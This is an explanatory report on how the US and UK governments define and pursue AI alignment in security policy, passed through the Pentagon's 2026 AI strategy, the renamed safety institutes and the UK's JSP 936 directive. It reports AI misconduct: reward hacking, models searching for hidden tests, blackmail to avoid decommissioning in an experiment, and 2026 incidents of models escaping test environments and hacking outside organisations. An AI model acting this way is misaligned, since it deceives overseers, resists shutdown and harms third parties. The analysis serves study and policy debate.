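# How governments define and pursue AI alignment goals within security policy

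## What does "alignment" mean when a government uses the word?

AI alignment is the degree to which an AI system pursues the objectives and respects the limits that a named party intends. A misaligned system pursues some other objective, which is different from lacking the ability to achieve the intended one. Machine learning researchers developed these ideas to describe a technical problem. Governments now use the same words in security policy, often without saying whose intentions they mean.

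In January 2026 the US Department of Defense, which has called itself the Department of War since September 2025, issued a strategy for adopting AI quickly. In it, the department accepted that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". *Off Target* (2026), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, points out that the strategy does not define alignment. The paper gives a detailed account of what misalignment would mean in military and intelligence work.

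### How a trained system acquires the wrong objective

Engineers write conventional software as explicit rules, which they can trace to check what a system will do. Accidents have pushed armed forces to invest in such checks for decades. In 1991, a software timing error kept a Patriot missile battery from intercepting an Iraqi Scud, which killed 28 American soldiers at Dhahran.

The neural networks behind today's most capable AI systems cannot be checked in the same way. Developers train a network rather than programming it rule by rule. They run data through it, score the output, and adjust its numerical parameters, which may number in the trillions, until the scores improve. Any goal the network has learned is spread across those parameters, and CNAS stresses that engineers cannot find it by inspecting the code.

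A growing share of recent progress has come from reinforcement learning, in which the system receives a numerical reward for completing a task. If the reward is a poor measure of what the developer wants, the system may learn to collect it without doing the job, which researchers call reward hacking. Even with a correct reward, the system may learn to pursue something that merely accompanied success during training, a problem called goal misgeneralisation.

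OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes an early case of reward hacking. A person watched pairs of short video clips and chose the one closer to the goal. The software inferred a reward from those choices, trained on it, and produced new clips to compare. A robot arm that was supposed to grasp an object instead learned to hold its hand in the camera's line of sight, which looked like a successful grasp to the person watching the clip. The researchers solved this by adding thick white lines to the scene to help the evaluators judge depth, without changing the learning method.

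The problem has persisted in frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) recorded exploit rates ranging from zero, for two Anthropic models, to 13.9 per cent, for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which suggests that the behaviour is not inevitable. However, a model that scores zero on one test may still exploit another. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) gave coding models hard, unseen problems in an environment from which the answer could not leak. Nearly every model still tried to recover the answer, first from the project's version history and, in some cases, by searching the file system for hidden tests. Gui attributes this to earlier training in environments where such searches had worked.

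*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gives the standard example of goal misgeneralisation. The researchers trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which a character avoids enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The agent received a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent still ran capably to the right-hand end but generally ignored the coin. It had learned to go right instead of to get the coin, because doing either had led to the same reward in training.

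Placing the coin at random in just 2 per cent of the training levels brought a large improvement. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), by a second team, found that scattering coins across the rightmost fifth of the level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere. This is encouraging, but the experimenters knew which feature to vary, and a defence ministry preparing for a war that has not happened usually does not. CNAS gives the example of a system trained for tactical success with no regard for escalation. Winning the engagement might serve the national interest in every exercise, and the two might conflict only in a real crisis.

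### Telling misalignment from other failures

A system that plans supply routes for an army is unreliable if it sometimes picks a slow road because it handles weather badly. It is misaligned if it has learned to minimise *reported* delays and so favours depots that under-report them. The two faults may look identical from headquarters, but they call for different responses, because greater ability helps an unreliable planner but makes a misaligned one more effective at the wrong task. CNAS adds that a misaligned system may pass its tests because the wrong objective produces correct-looking behaviour under test conditions, and that its errors tend to accumulate in one direction, while those of an unreliable system may correct themselves.

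Langosco and colleagues define this distinction formally. Let *R* be the reward the designers intended and τ the path the agent takes through a new environment. They compare the probability of τ if the agent is pursuing some reward, *p*<sub>agt</sub>(τ), with its probability if the agent is a device with no goal, *p*<sub>dev</sub>(τ). Goal misgeneralisation occurs when the agent scores poorly on *R* and, on average, *p*<sub>agt</sub>(τ) > *p*<sub>dev</sub>(τ). An agent that falls into a pit lacks ability, whereas one that clears the pit and runs past the coin has the wrong goal. They caution that the line is harder to draw outside reinforcement learning, for example in systems that only classify images, and many military systems are of that type.

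Tampering produces a third kind of fault in the route planner. An enemy might alter the planner's training examples so that convoys favour a particular bridge. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office lists this as data poisoning in its lexicon of AI terms. A compromised model may behave much like a misaligned one, and many of the same tools detect both. But misalignment can emerge from ordinary training without an adversary, so counter-intelligence work will not prevent it.

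In cases of misuse, the fault lies with the user. An officer with a valid login might use the planner to move private goods, and the system would do exactly what the officer wanted. The nearest entry in the lexicon is "off-label use", which covers making a model perform functions that nobody explicitly intended or permitted. Misuse also shows a difficulty with the whole vocabulary, because the planner is aligned with the officer but not with the army. Whether the episode counts as a failure of alignment depends on which of the two one means.

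Alignment also does not guarantee safety. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that AI developers have conflated the two and so departed from established military standards. Under those standards, safety engineers assess whether a system can endanger its surroundings, whatever its designers intended, so a weapon that performs exactly as intended can still be hazardous. The paper also dismisses alignment measures as subjective and reliant on hypothetical scenarios. That criticism is harder to sustain against results such as Gui's, which record what models did when given real coding tasks, but the distinction between alignment and safety still holds.

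### The official definitions

The Chief Digital and AI Office defines alignment, for generative AI only, as a measure of whether a model's conduct and output reflect "human preferences or values". It cites a keyword list for BIG-bench, a set of language-model tests that Google researchers created. A companion entry describes the "alignment problem" as a mismatch with "human moral or aesthetic preferences". Neither entry mentions orders, missions or rules of engagement, or specifies which humans it means. The entry on jailbreaking refers to methods that make a model override its "alignment safeguards", where "alignment" clearly means the restrictions a developer has built in.

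The lexicon describes what a commander would probably want from an aligned system under a different entry, "governable". A governable capability fulfils its intended function, can detect and avoid unintended consequences, and allows people to disengage or deactivate it if it behaves in unintended ways. The office took this entry from the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI, which predate its interest in frontier models. American policy has continued to favour such terms. *Assurance of Frontier AI Built for National Security* (2025), which draws on the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, presents reliability and governability as prerequisites for adopting AI in defence and treats misalignment as a threat to both.

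British ministers have used the word "alignment" more freely. The UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*, a July 2025 press release announcing a research fund, quotes the then Science Secretary, Peter Kyle, as saying that alignment is about "making systems behave as we want them to", so that they always act "in our best interests". Elsewhere in the release, the aim is for AI to behave "as designed" or to keep following "our goals". These are separate tests, because a system can behave as designed without doing what "we" want, and what people want is not always in their interests. The "we" might be the government, the British public or humanity at large.

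The UK Ministry of Defence prefers the word "dependable". *JSP 936 V1.1 Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), a directive to the ministry's own staff, treats dependability as how far the user can rely on the "safe, secure and correct operation" of a system within a given context, including the task, the environment and the part that people play. The ministry declined to set a scale for dependability. It requires instead that confidence in a system match the reliance placed on it, and it makes named risk owners judge the evidence throughout the system's life. The same model could therefore be dependable for personnel records and undependable for planning an attack. This approach suits procurement because an official can gather evidence about performance in a context without having to establish what goal a network is actually pursuing. Its weakness is that evidence from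 one context may be a poor guide to the next, as CoinRun illustrates.

"Trustworthy" is broader still. The Pentagon's lexicon uses the meaning given by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which lists characteristics such as validity, security, explainability and privacy, and acknowledges that they usually involve trade-offs. "Controllable" is narrower. According to *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), alignment with the developer is sufficient for control but not necessary, because adequate safeguards might also contain an unaligned system. Researchers dispute whether any safeguards would be adequate for a highly capable unaligned system. The control described here is the developer's, so even a model perfectly aligned with its developer is little help to an armed force that wants control for itself.

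International scientific bodies have not settled on a definition of alignment. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* acknowledges that the term has many definitions, some of them incompatible. Scientists largely do not know what coherent goals or values current models have, if any, so in practice researchers use a simpler definition, "ensuring that AI behaves as intended".

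### Whose intentions count

A definition of alignment that uses the word "intended" must specify whose intentions count. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) says that, depending on the context, misalignment may mean conflict with the intentions or values of developers, operators, users, particular communities or society as a whole. In 2020, the philosopher Iason Gabriel separated the normative task of deciding which values a system should follow from the technical task of building them in, a distinction that *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) restates. Progress on the technical task does not settle the normative one and may well make it more pressing, since who gives the instructions matters more when a model follows them more faithfully.

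Some military researchers say explicitly that AI should be aligned to commanders. *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* (2025) defines alignment as consistency with the goals, ethical constraints and rules of engagement "set by human commanders", and adds that the system must stay within lawful orders. This condition places the law above the commander, but it leaves open what happens when the law permits something that the developer or the public does not accept.

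As a plausible example, suppose that an intelligence agency lawfully holds records of who phoned whom, when and for how long, for millions of its own country's residents. An analyst asks a frontier model to map one suspect's contacts, then to flag everyone in the data with a similar calling pattern.

The analyst who operates the model wants a complete answer quickly. The analyst's commander wants a short list that serves the mission, and might regard ten thousand names as a failure. The state wants the model to do whatever the law allows. Its purchase contract may include an "any lawful use" clause, which lets the government use the model for every lawful purpose regardless of the developer's own policy. According to an expert comment from the University of Oxford (2026), the Pentagon ordered in January 2026 that all its AI contracts include such a clause within 180 days. The developer may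 forbid mass surveillance in its usage policy, the contract terms on what nobody may do with its model, and may have trained the model to refuse such requests. Members of the public may expect more privacy than the statutes give them.

That expectation has some basis. According to Scientific American, the US government defended its bulk collection of telephone records after Edward Snowden disclosed secret surveillance programmes. It argued that such data lacked the protection given to the content of calls. The debate then concerned searches by human analysts. A model can search everyone's records at once, and the law was not written with that in mind. Peter Asaro, a co-founder of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, argues that asking an AI to look at any mass collection of data is already mass surveillance.

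If the model runs the search, it is aligned with the analyst and the state but misaligned with the developer. If it refuses, the reverse is true. The refusal involves neither reward hacking nor misgeneralisation, because the model is doing what its developer trained it to do, but the agency may still describe it as unreliable. A model that ran the search and then alerted a journalist would probably satisfy none of the parties with authority over it, though some citizens might approve. CNAS lists inappropriate whistleblowing as one form that military misalignment could take. Researchers cannot use a laboratory test to decide which of these outcomes is aligned until someone has specified whose intentions count.

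### Why civilian goals transfer badly

Developers of commercial models have often trained them to be helpful, honest and harmless. CNAS argues that national security work routinely conflicts with all three aims. An analyst cleared for one programme may ask about another, and the model should then withhold the answer. Protecting an operation may require a cover story that an adversary will believe, and using force means causing harm deliberately, even when the force is discriminate and lawful.

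Removing the three traits would not solve the problem, because the armed forces need a model to make the same distinction as an officer, who may deceive the enemy but not a superior. The model has to use secrecy and deception when someone with authority has approved them, and only then. Developers have begun to write specifications that rank sources of authority and set constraints, and to train models to apply them according to context. CNAS considers this a meaningfully harder problem than training a model to be generally honest.

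There is some evidence on whether such behaviour spreads beyond its intended setting. CNAS reports research by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, in which models that learned to reward hack in one setting became more inclined to sabotage and deception in others. When the researchers framed the hacking as acceptable during training, the wider misbehaviour did not follow. Explicit authorisation may therefore help to contain deception, although the experiments concerned shortcuts to a reward, and deceiving an enemy under orders may generalise differently. CNAS found only limited research into whether military settings alter a model's tendency to misbehave.

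CNAS suspects that military use makes AI alignment worse. War generates situations unlike anything in training, and an adversary will try to create more of them. Training data also contains many stories in which military AI turns on its operators, and there is evidence that such stories can influence a model's behavior. CNAS's examples of the result, such as a model that secretly stores passwords to keep its access to outside systems, are extrapolated from laboratory findings, not observed in the field.

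*Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* concedes that complete assurance of alignment is arguably impossible in an open-ended environment. It suggests thresholds instead, under which a system might pass if extensive testing shows no breach of certain constraints. Heavier constraints may make the system less effective, so a military that sets the threshold is also deciding how much performance to give up.

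## Why do governments treat alignment as a security matter?

How much performance a government will give up for better alignment depends on which danger worries it most. Officials have described five dangers. A misaligned system could fail in combat, and a very capable one could escape human control. A supplier's values could interfere with military operations. A model could spread a rival state's ideology or one that the government rejects at home. An adversary could pull ahead while a cautious government is still testing. This last danger is a reason to tolerate some misalignment, and the Pentagon has ranked it above the danger of misalignment itself.

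### Failure in combat

Armed forces have long dealt with automated weapons that behave unexpectedly. In 2003, Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three allied service members. CNAS treats these as reliability failures and fears similar harm if an AI system misidentifies targets, misreads the rules of engagement or ignores the risk of escalation. Misalignment could make such failures harder to stop, because a system with the wrong objective is more likely to resist an operator's corrections. If most of the armed forces relied on one family of models, the same flaw could appear in many systems at once. CNAS therefore advises agencies to consider buying from at least two independent developers for sensitive work.

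Congress addressed this concern in the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2026. According to CNAS, the Act requires the Pentagon to develop standard frameworks for assessing AI models, and the intelligence agencies to set standards for testing models before acquiring them. The UK directive on dependable AI serves a similar purpose. CNAS wants American officials to go further and treat misalignment as a separate problem from ordinary unreliability.

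### Loss of control

Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. The British Science Secretary raised this danger in a February 2025 letter to the chair of the House of Commons science committee, warning that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people who misuse them (Kyle, 2025). He cited the *International AI Safety Report* and conceded that the full extent of these risks was still unknown.

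The evidence in 2025 came mostly from experiments. In one that Anthropic reported that June, models that could read and send email at a simulated company discovered that an executive was having an affair. Leading models regularly resorted to blackmail to avoid being decommissioned. The researchers acknowledged that a real deployment was unlikely to contain so many cues for misconduct at once. CNAS worries more about a model copying itself to outside computers, where its operators would have few ways to change it or shut it down. It judged that models in 2025 weren't skilled enough at hacking to do this from a reasonably secure system, but were improving quickly.

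In July 2026, developers disclosed that models had broken into real computer systems during tests. OpenAI announced on 21 July that two of its most advanced models had escaped a closed test environment and breached Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. According to The Daily Signal's *Trump Reveals if He's Looking at AI Controls*, Hugging Face counted 17,600 hacking actions by the two models between 9 and 13 July. A week after its first announcement, OpenAI said the models had also compromised accounts on other platforms while trying to reach their target.

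Anthropic then searched the records of its own tests. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, describes how Claude models gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfigured test environment had connected them to the internet. The UK AI Security Institute reported a separate case on 4 August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) recounts that the institute had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access for a test, and that the model used it to take a series of unauthorised actions. Other developers had similar incidents, including those covered in CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) and The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies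 in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026).

American officials responded to the OpenAI breach in different ways. Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026) reported that President Trump's top technology adviser was monitoring it. Some members of Congress seemed to treat the breach as a problem of control and proposed an "AI Kill Switch Act", which would let federal authorities halt a model. House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026) treated it largely as a lapse in security practice and wrote to OpenAI to question how rigorously the company secured and monitored its test environments. Trump told reporters that he did not want to restrict the companies "from doing great work here".

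These cases show models overrunning limits that their developers intended, but none was a full loss of control. Hugging Face's staff had detected and disrupted the intrusion by the time OpenAI contacted them, and Anthropic had run its models without the safeguards that it builds into its commercial products. In September, after finding a fourth case of its own, Anthropic judged its models' behaviour misaligned because they had discounted evidence that the systems were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt at concealment. In *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* (Johnson, 2026), security specialists argue that established controls can largely contain such threats. Anthropic's three July cases support this view, since a correct configuration would have kept the models offline. The OpenAI case is less reassuring because its models broke out of an environment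 that the company had meant to be sealed.

### Suppliers' values and rivals' ideologies

The remaining arguments appear in the Pentagon's official AI strategy. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth signed the six-page memorandum to senior officials, commanders and agency directors on 9 January 2026, and the Department of War (2026) released it three days later. Its purpose is to turn the Pentagon into an "AI-first" fighting force. Hegseth set up seven projects to lead this change, including one that develops AI agents for battle management and another that gives commercial models to three million military and civilian staff.

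The memorandum is an order to the department, not a statute. A new "Barrier Removal Board" may waive the department's own requirements but not those set by statute. The law firm Holland & Knight, advising contractors in *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda*, expects the memorandum, one of three the Pentagon issued that day, to change how the department buys AI. Its effect on older policy is less clear. Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon's new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026) notes that Hegseth did not mention ethical use but did not explicitly rescind the preference for meaningful human control over autonomous weapons. He did instruct the Chief Digital and AI Office to bring existing AI guidance into line with his directives.

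Hegseth wrote that the Pentagon must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications", and his remedy was the "any lawful use" clause in supplier contracts. The security argument is that a commander who depends on a model should not discover during an operation that its developer has ruled out the task. This argument has some merit even if the developer's values are admirable, because the commander needs to know in advance what the system will do. But even if a contract removes a restriction, the model may still refuse the task because of its training.

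The argument also assumes that a supplier's restrictions express only its values. According to The Decoder's *The Pentagon's new AI playbook treats slow adoption as a bigger risk*, federal officials cut off government use of Anthropic's models when the company kept its limits on fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. CNAS attributes the dispute partly to different views on how to handle reliability and alignment in military settings. A developer may forbid a use because it thinks the model is not yet good enough for it, and a commander would want to know that.

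Officials worry about ideology from both foreign and domestic sources. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, issued in June 2025, directs a federal testing centre to look for "malign foreign influence", backdoors and other covert behaviour in adversaries' AI systems. The centre has since assessed several Chinese models, including ones from DeepSeek and Z.ai. Hegseth, concerned about domestic ideology, barred models whose ideological "tuning" interferes with truthful answers and said diversity, equity and inclusion had no place in his department.

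If a developer trains a model to repeat its government's political line, a model that does so is aligned with the developer. The buyer objects that the model serves someone else's intentions. That is a reasonable security concern, especially for an agency that uses a foreign model to summarise intelligence. The concern is harder to assess in domestic models, because testers can search for a backdoor without settling any political question, but someone must decide what a neutral answer would be before they can identify unwanted ideology.

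### Is delay the greater risk?

In a paragraph headed "Speed Wins", Hegseth predicts that military AI will be a race for the foreseeable future and concludes that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". The Decoder reports that the US Navy has since adopted the same trade-off in its AI strategy.

The claim is hard to dispute if it means only that armed forces should not wait for perfect alignment. No frontier model is perfectly aligned, so they would never field one. The claim could also mean, more strongly, that speed should take priority at any likely level of misalignment. Hegseth did not say which he meant, but the instructions in his memorandum favour speed and set no measure of alignment. He ordered monthly reports on how quickly the leading projects deploy their systems. He also made the ability to field new models within 30 days of public release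 a primary criterion for buying them, and listed test and evaluation among the areas in which officials must remove "blockers".

The stronger claim depends on a comparison that one can write down. Suppose that the Pentagon could field a model now, or spend a period *t* testing and improving it first. Fielding it now is the better choice if

*A*(*t*) > *N* × [*p*<sub>0</sub> − *p*<sub>*t*</sub>] × *c*

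Here *A*(*t*) is the military advantage lost by waiting, and *N* is the number of times people will use the model. The chance that misalignment causes an error in any one use is *p*<sub>0</sub> without the extra work and *p*<sub>*t*</sub> with it, and *c* is the average harm from such an error. The right-hand side is therefore the harm that waiting would prevent.

The claim holds only if errors do little harm or are easy to reverse. That is plausible when a model drafts a routine memo and someone reads the result, but much less plausible when a model helps to choose targets or manage a crisis, where one error could outweigh the benefits of a great many quick successes. Hegseth applied the claim to both kinds of work. Errors must also be largely independent of one another. If they tend in one direction, as CNAS expects of misaligned systems, or if the same flaw affects thousands of users on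 the same day, the total harm could be far greater than the claim implies.

Hegseth's argument also requires that waiting achieve little, and the state of the science gives this some support. CNAS finds few robust signals of whether developers' current alignment efforts are sufficient, so a few more months of testing might not reveal a serious flaw. But because of the same uncertainty, nobody can show that *p*<sub>0</sub> is small.

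The delay matters only if a rival is moving fast enough for it to change who is ahead, and if the rival's systems work. Hegseth offered no estimate of any rival's speed, and wrote that the United States already had a lead to build on. The Decoder cites an analysis by Georgetown University researchers of thousands of procurement requests from China's armed forces, which shows that the Chinese military is testing AI for uncrewed combat vehicles, ship tracking and target selection. This is good evidence of effort, but not of how soon the systems will be ready. A rival that rushes misaligned systems into service may also do itself more harm than good.

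CNAS questions whether speed and alignment are opposed. Until recently, models were not capable enough for the most valuable military work. As they improve, their use depends more on whether they can be trusted. Agencies currently restrict what their systems can access and do. An analytical model has access to only some of the data, a planning model cannot carry out its plans, and a hacking model works in an isolated environment. Lifting these restrictions would make these systems more useful, but only if commanders had reason to rely on them. On this view, the advantage goes to whoever can trust their systems with the most, and neglecting alignment eventually slows adoption.

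Adoption so far shows little sign of this limit. The Decoder reports that GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for commercial models, grew from 80,000 daily users at its launch in December 2025 to 1.5 million in June 2026. Hegseth could also argue that armed forces learn to trust a system by using it, and he ordered continuous field experiments with feedback "within days not years". Such experiments should reveal faults that appear quickly, but not an objective that differs from the intended one only in a real crisis. CNAS also assumes that commanders who lack grounds for trust will hold back, but in wartime they may lift the restrictions anyway.

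### New names for the safety institutes

The change in priorities is also visible in the two bodies that Britain and the United States had set up to test frontier models. On 14 February 2025, at the Munich Security Conference, Kyle announced that the UK AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* states that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. In a letter to MPs, Kyle assigned those subjects to other programmes in his department. The institute gained closer ties to defence scientists and a criminal misuse team, which works with the Home Office on problems such as AI-generated images of child sexual abuse.

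Kyle insisted that the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said that it had focused on security from the start. The institute kept its central task of testing advanced models for serious dangers. The announcement listed only harms that people might cause with AI, such as weapons, cyber-attacks and fraud, but Kyle made clear in a letter ten days later that the remit still included danger from the models themselves.

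In June 2025, the US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick complained that officials had used national security as a pretext for "censorship and regulations". The centre stayed within the National Institute of Standards and Technology and kept its voluntary agreements with developers. Its evaluations would focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". It would also compare American and foreign systems and oppose "burdensome" foreign regulation of American technology. Lutnick did not include loss of control or alignment among the centre's duties, and CNAS has since urged it to add alignment.

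Observers disagreed about how much had changed. Carvao (2025) saw a move away from long-term risk and public accountability towards innovation, speed and global competitiveness. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, published a statement welcoming the "continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". The centre's duties support both views, because it still tests models for grave dangers but must now also promote the industry that makes them.

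The American body has since been given a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. On 29 September 2026, Trump signed an order making "Super Intelligence" the federal government's preferred term for AI, according to *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (Compton, 2026). NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists almost the same duties as in 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI", and these still don't include loss of control.

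### What the security framing costs and brings

Critics object that treating alignment as security narrows the goals that governments pursue. Bias is an alignment problem when a system is meant to treat people fairly, yet the British institute set it aside. The American emphasis on "demonstrable" risks also narrows these goals by favouring dangers that someone has already demonstrated. Before July 2026, it gave officials little reason to examine loss of control.

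The framing also encourages secrecy. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report from November, found that the American centre had stopped publishing its research and that officials had recently asked it to report informally to the White House. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported in September that the administration had finalised its voluntary rules for testing frontier models but not released them. Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) reported the same month that the White House wanted to secure American systems before OpenAI and Anthropic shared new models with partners.

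Governments may have good reasons to keep a list of weaknesses in their networks secret, but if testers do not share their methods and results, others cannot check them or learn from them. After the July breach, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, told Axios that no single company "working in secret" would solve AI safety (*OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*, 2026). The same applies to governments. Some information is public, since NIST now lists new practices for handling incidents during training and evaluation, and a draft guide open for public comment until February 2027.

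The third part of the objection concerns racing between governments. Hegseth wrote of an "AI arms race" and told officials to weigh risks "as if we were at war". If rival governments reason the same way, each will take the other's haste as evidence that waiting is too dangerous.

Defenders of the security framing reply that it brings money, access and authority, but the evidence on money is mixed. The American centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. Some people told the Associated Press that closer ties to the White House could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more funding. Both bodies have dropped "safety" from their names, so the change of name alone does not explain the difference in their budgets.

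Access to classified systems is a stronger reason for governments to treat alignment as a security matter. *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that a US official confirmed the government had tested the model on classified networks. Senator Mark Warner, citing the head of the National Security Agency, said the model had broken into almost all of them "not in weeks but in hours". Only a body with security clearance could run such a test. However, the test measured the model's capabilities, and this access will help with alignment only if agencies also use it to study whether models stay within the limits they are given.

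Governments that invoke security can also act quickly. In June 2026, the Trump administration ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using its two newest models, and the company complied by disabling the models for every customer. More than 100 cybersecurity specialists protested that the models were not uniquely good at hacking and that the order deprived defenders of useful tools. The administration had used its authority to control access to the models, and it restored that access several weeks later. The following month, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. This was a clearer failure of alignment, but Trump was reluctant to restrict the companies at all.

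## What have defence and intelligence bodies said their AI systems must do?

Governments had written down what they wanted from military AI well before models broke into outside systems in July 2026. Most Western lists of these requirements date from 2020 to 2022, when the AI entering service mainly classified images or searched sensor data for patterns. Officials concentrated on how staff should build and use such tools, and wrote much less about how a system should behave when its instructions conflict.

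### The lists of principles

The Pentagon adopted five ethical principles for AI in February 2020. "Responsible" means that staff must exercise appropriate judgement and care, and remain answerable for the AI they build and use. "Equitable" means that the department takes deliberate steps to minimise unintended bias. "Traceable" means that the relevant staff understand the technology and can audit its methods, data and documentation. "Reliable" means that a system has explicit, well-defined uses, and that the department tests it within those uses throughout its life. "Governable" means that people can switch a system off if it behaves in unintended ways.

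In July 2020 the US intelligence agencies published six AI principles about their own conduct. They promised to respect the law, be transparent and accountable, be objective and equitable, keep AI centred on people, make it secure and resilient, and draw on science and technology. A companion framework gives officers questions to answer about a system's purpose, its testing, and how much human involvement the risk calls for. The agencies describe the framework as a guide and not a checklist, so it sets no minimum standard that a system must meet.

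NATO adopted six principles in 2021. The list closely follows the Pentagon's wording on governability and adds lawfulness as a separate principle. The alliance calls it a baseline, since some members already had their own principles. The UK Ministry of Defence published five principles in *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* in June 2022, after more than 18 months of consultation with over 100 experts. Canada's 2024 defence AI strategy is mainly a plan for adopting AI, and ethics, safety and trust make up one of its five lines of effort. As a NATO member, Canada had already accepted the alliance's six principles.

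The Australian Department of Defence's *Policy Settings for Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2025) sets out five principles, along with duties to obey the law and to apply controls in proportion to risk. The settings also implement Australia's commitments under international declarations on military AI. Unlike the older lists, they expressly cover frontier models.

| Body | Mainly about what people do | Mainly about the system | Is a means of switching off among the principles? |
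|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon | Responsible, equitable, traceable | Reliable, governable | Yes |
| US intelligence agencies | Law and integrity, transparency and accountability, objectivity and equity, human-centred use, science and technology | Security and resilience | No |
| NATO | Lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, bias mitigation | Explainability and traceability, reliability, governability | Yes |
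| UK Ministry of Defence | Human-centricity, responsibility, bias and harm mitigation | Understanding, reliability | No |
| Australian Department of Defence | Accountability, human-centricity | Bias and harm mitigation, explainability, reliability and security | No |

The division is approximate, since explainability, for example, requires both a system designed to be understood and staff trained to understand it. Still, about half of the principles concern people, and a ministry that had named the person responsible for a system could comply with those principles even if the system were badly misaligned.

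None of the lists specifies whose orders take priority, when a system should deceive, or what it should refuse. A model that resisted being shut down would plainly breach the "governable" requirement, but it is unclear whether a model that declined a lawful order because its developer had trained it to would breach any requirement. This gap matters for frontier models, which can receive conflicting instructions from several people at once, though it hardly mattered for software that labelled photographs.

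### How Britain turns a principle into a requirement

JSP 936, the UK Ministry of Defence's directive on dependable AI, gives an unusually full public account of the steps from a principle to a working system. The ministry describes the directive as its principal policy framework for adopting AI safely and responsibly.

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024) covers AI for logistics planning, but not predictive text on a phone or low-risk office tools. If a logistics command wants AI to plan its supply routes, its parent organisation must have a Responsible AI Senior Officer, who makes sure each AI project has suitable ethical assurance. The project's leader must inform this officer if the planner carries medium or high risk. Every year the organisation's board sends a statement of ethical assurance, with auditable evidence, to the Second Permanent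 Secretary, one of the ministry's most senior civil servants.

The project team identifies everyone the planner could affect, such as drivers, the units awaiting supplies and civilians who live along the roads. It assesses the good and bad effects on each group, then rates the ethical risk by impact and likelihood. The rating determines who must approve the project:

- For a minor or moderate risk, the organisation can approve the project itself.
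- For a major risk, approval comes from a body that oversees the whole of defence, such as the committee that approves large investments.
- For a severe or critical risk, the decision goes to the Second Permanent Secretary or, exceptionally, to ministers.

Weapons and novel or contentious uses receive special attention under this scheme. For anything rated major or above, the team should also record why it chose AI over existing technology.

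The rating is based on *residual* risk, the risk that remains if every safeguard works as intended. This is ordinary practice in safety engineering, but it works poorly for misalignment. If the team wrongly believes that its tests would reveal a bad objective, it will rate the planner's risk too low, and the decision will go to someone too junior.

The team must then produce evidence. It defines the planner's operational design domain, which is the set of conditions in which the planner should work, including terrain, weather and the quality of incoming data. The team keeps three separate sets of data, one for training the planner, one for testing it during development, and one that a different team uses to verify the result. It has to show that the planner performs well up to the edges of the domain and behaves safely beyond them. Whenever the team retrains the planner, it repeats the old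 tests and runs new ones, because a network can lose abilities as it gains others. Once the planner is in service, staff monitor it and must withdraw it for review if it behaves unacceptably.

Systems bought from suppliers have to meet the same standard. If a supplier cannot provide enough evidence, the UK Ministry of Defence may need to develop its own way to fill the gap, and if the uncertainty is too great, it must not adopt AI. A developer that closely guards its training methods could find it hard to provide enough evidence.

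The ministry uses route planning to illustrate another test. If people used to plan the routes, the team may argue that the risk of failure is no greater with AI than with human planners. This is a sensible standard for an unreliable planner but a weaker one for a misaligned planner, which might make errors at the same rate as people but all in the same direction.

The directive also lets a team adapt a requirement it cannot meet, as long as the team assesses and manages the added risk. In a cover note of November 2024, the ministry described the directive as in many ways an "aiming point or ideal end state", because many of the supporting tools were still in development. One of these is a toolkit for assessing ethical risk, which begins with a quick triage, according to the UK Ministry of Defence's *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel minutes 27 September 2024* (2024). The ministry has not released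 the part of the directive that contains it, so outsiders cannot see the thresholds between its ratings.

### Directive 3000.09 and human judgment

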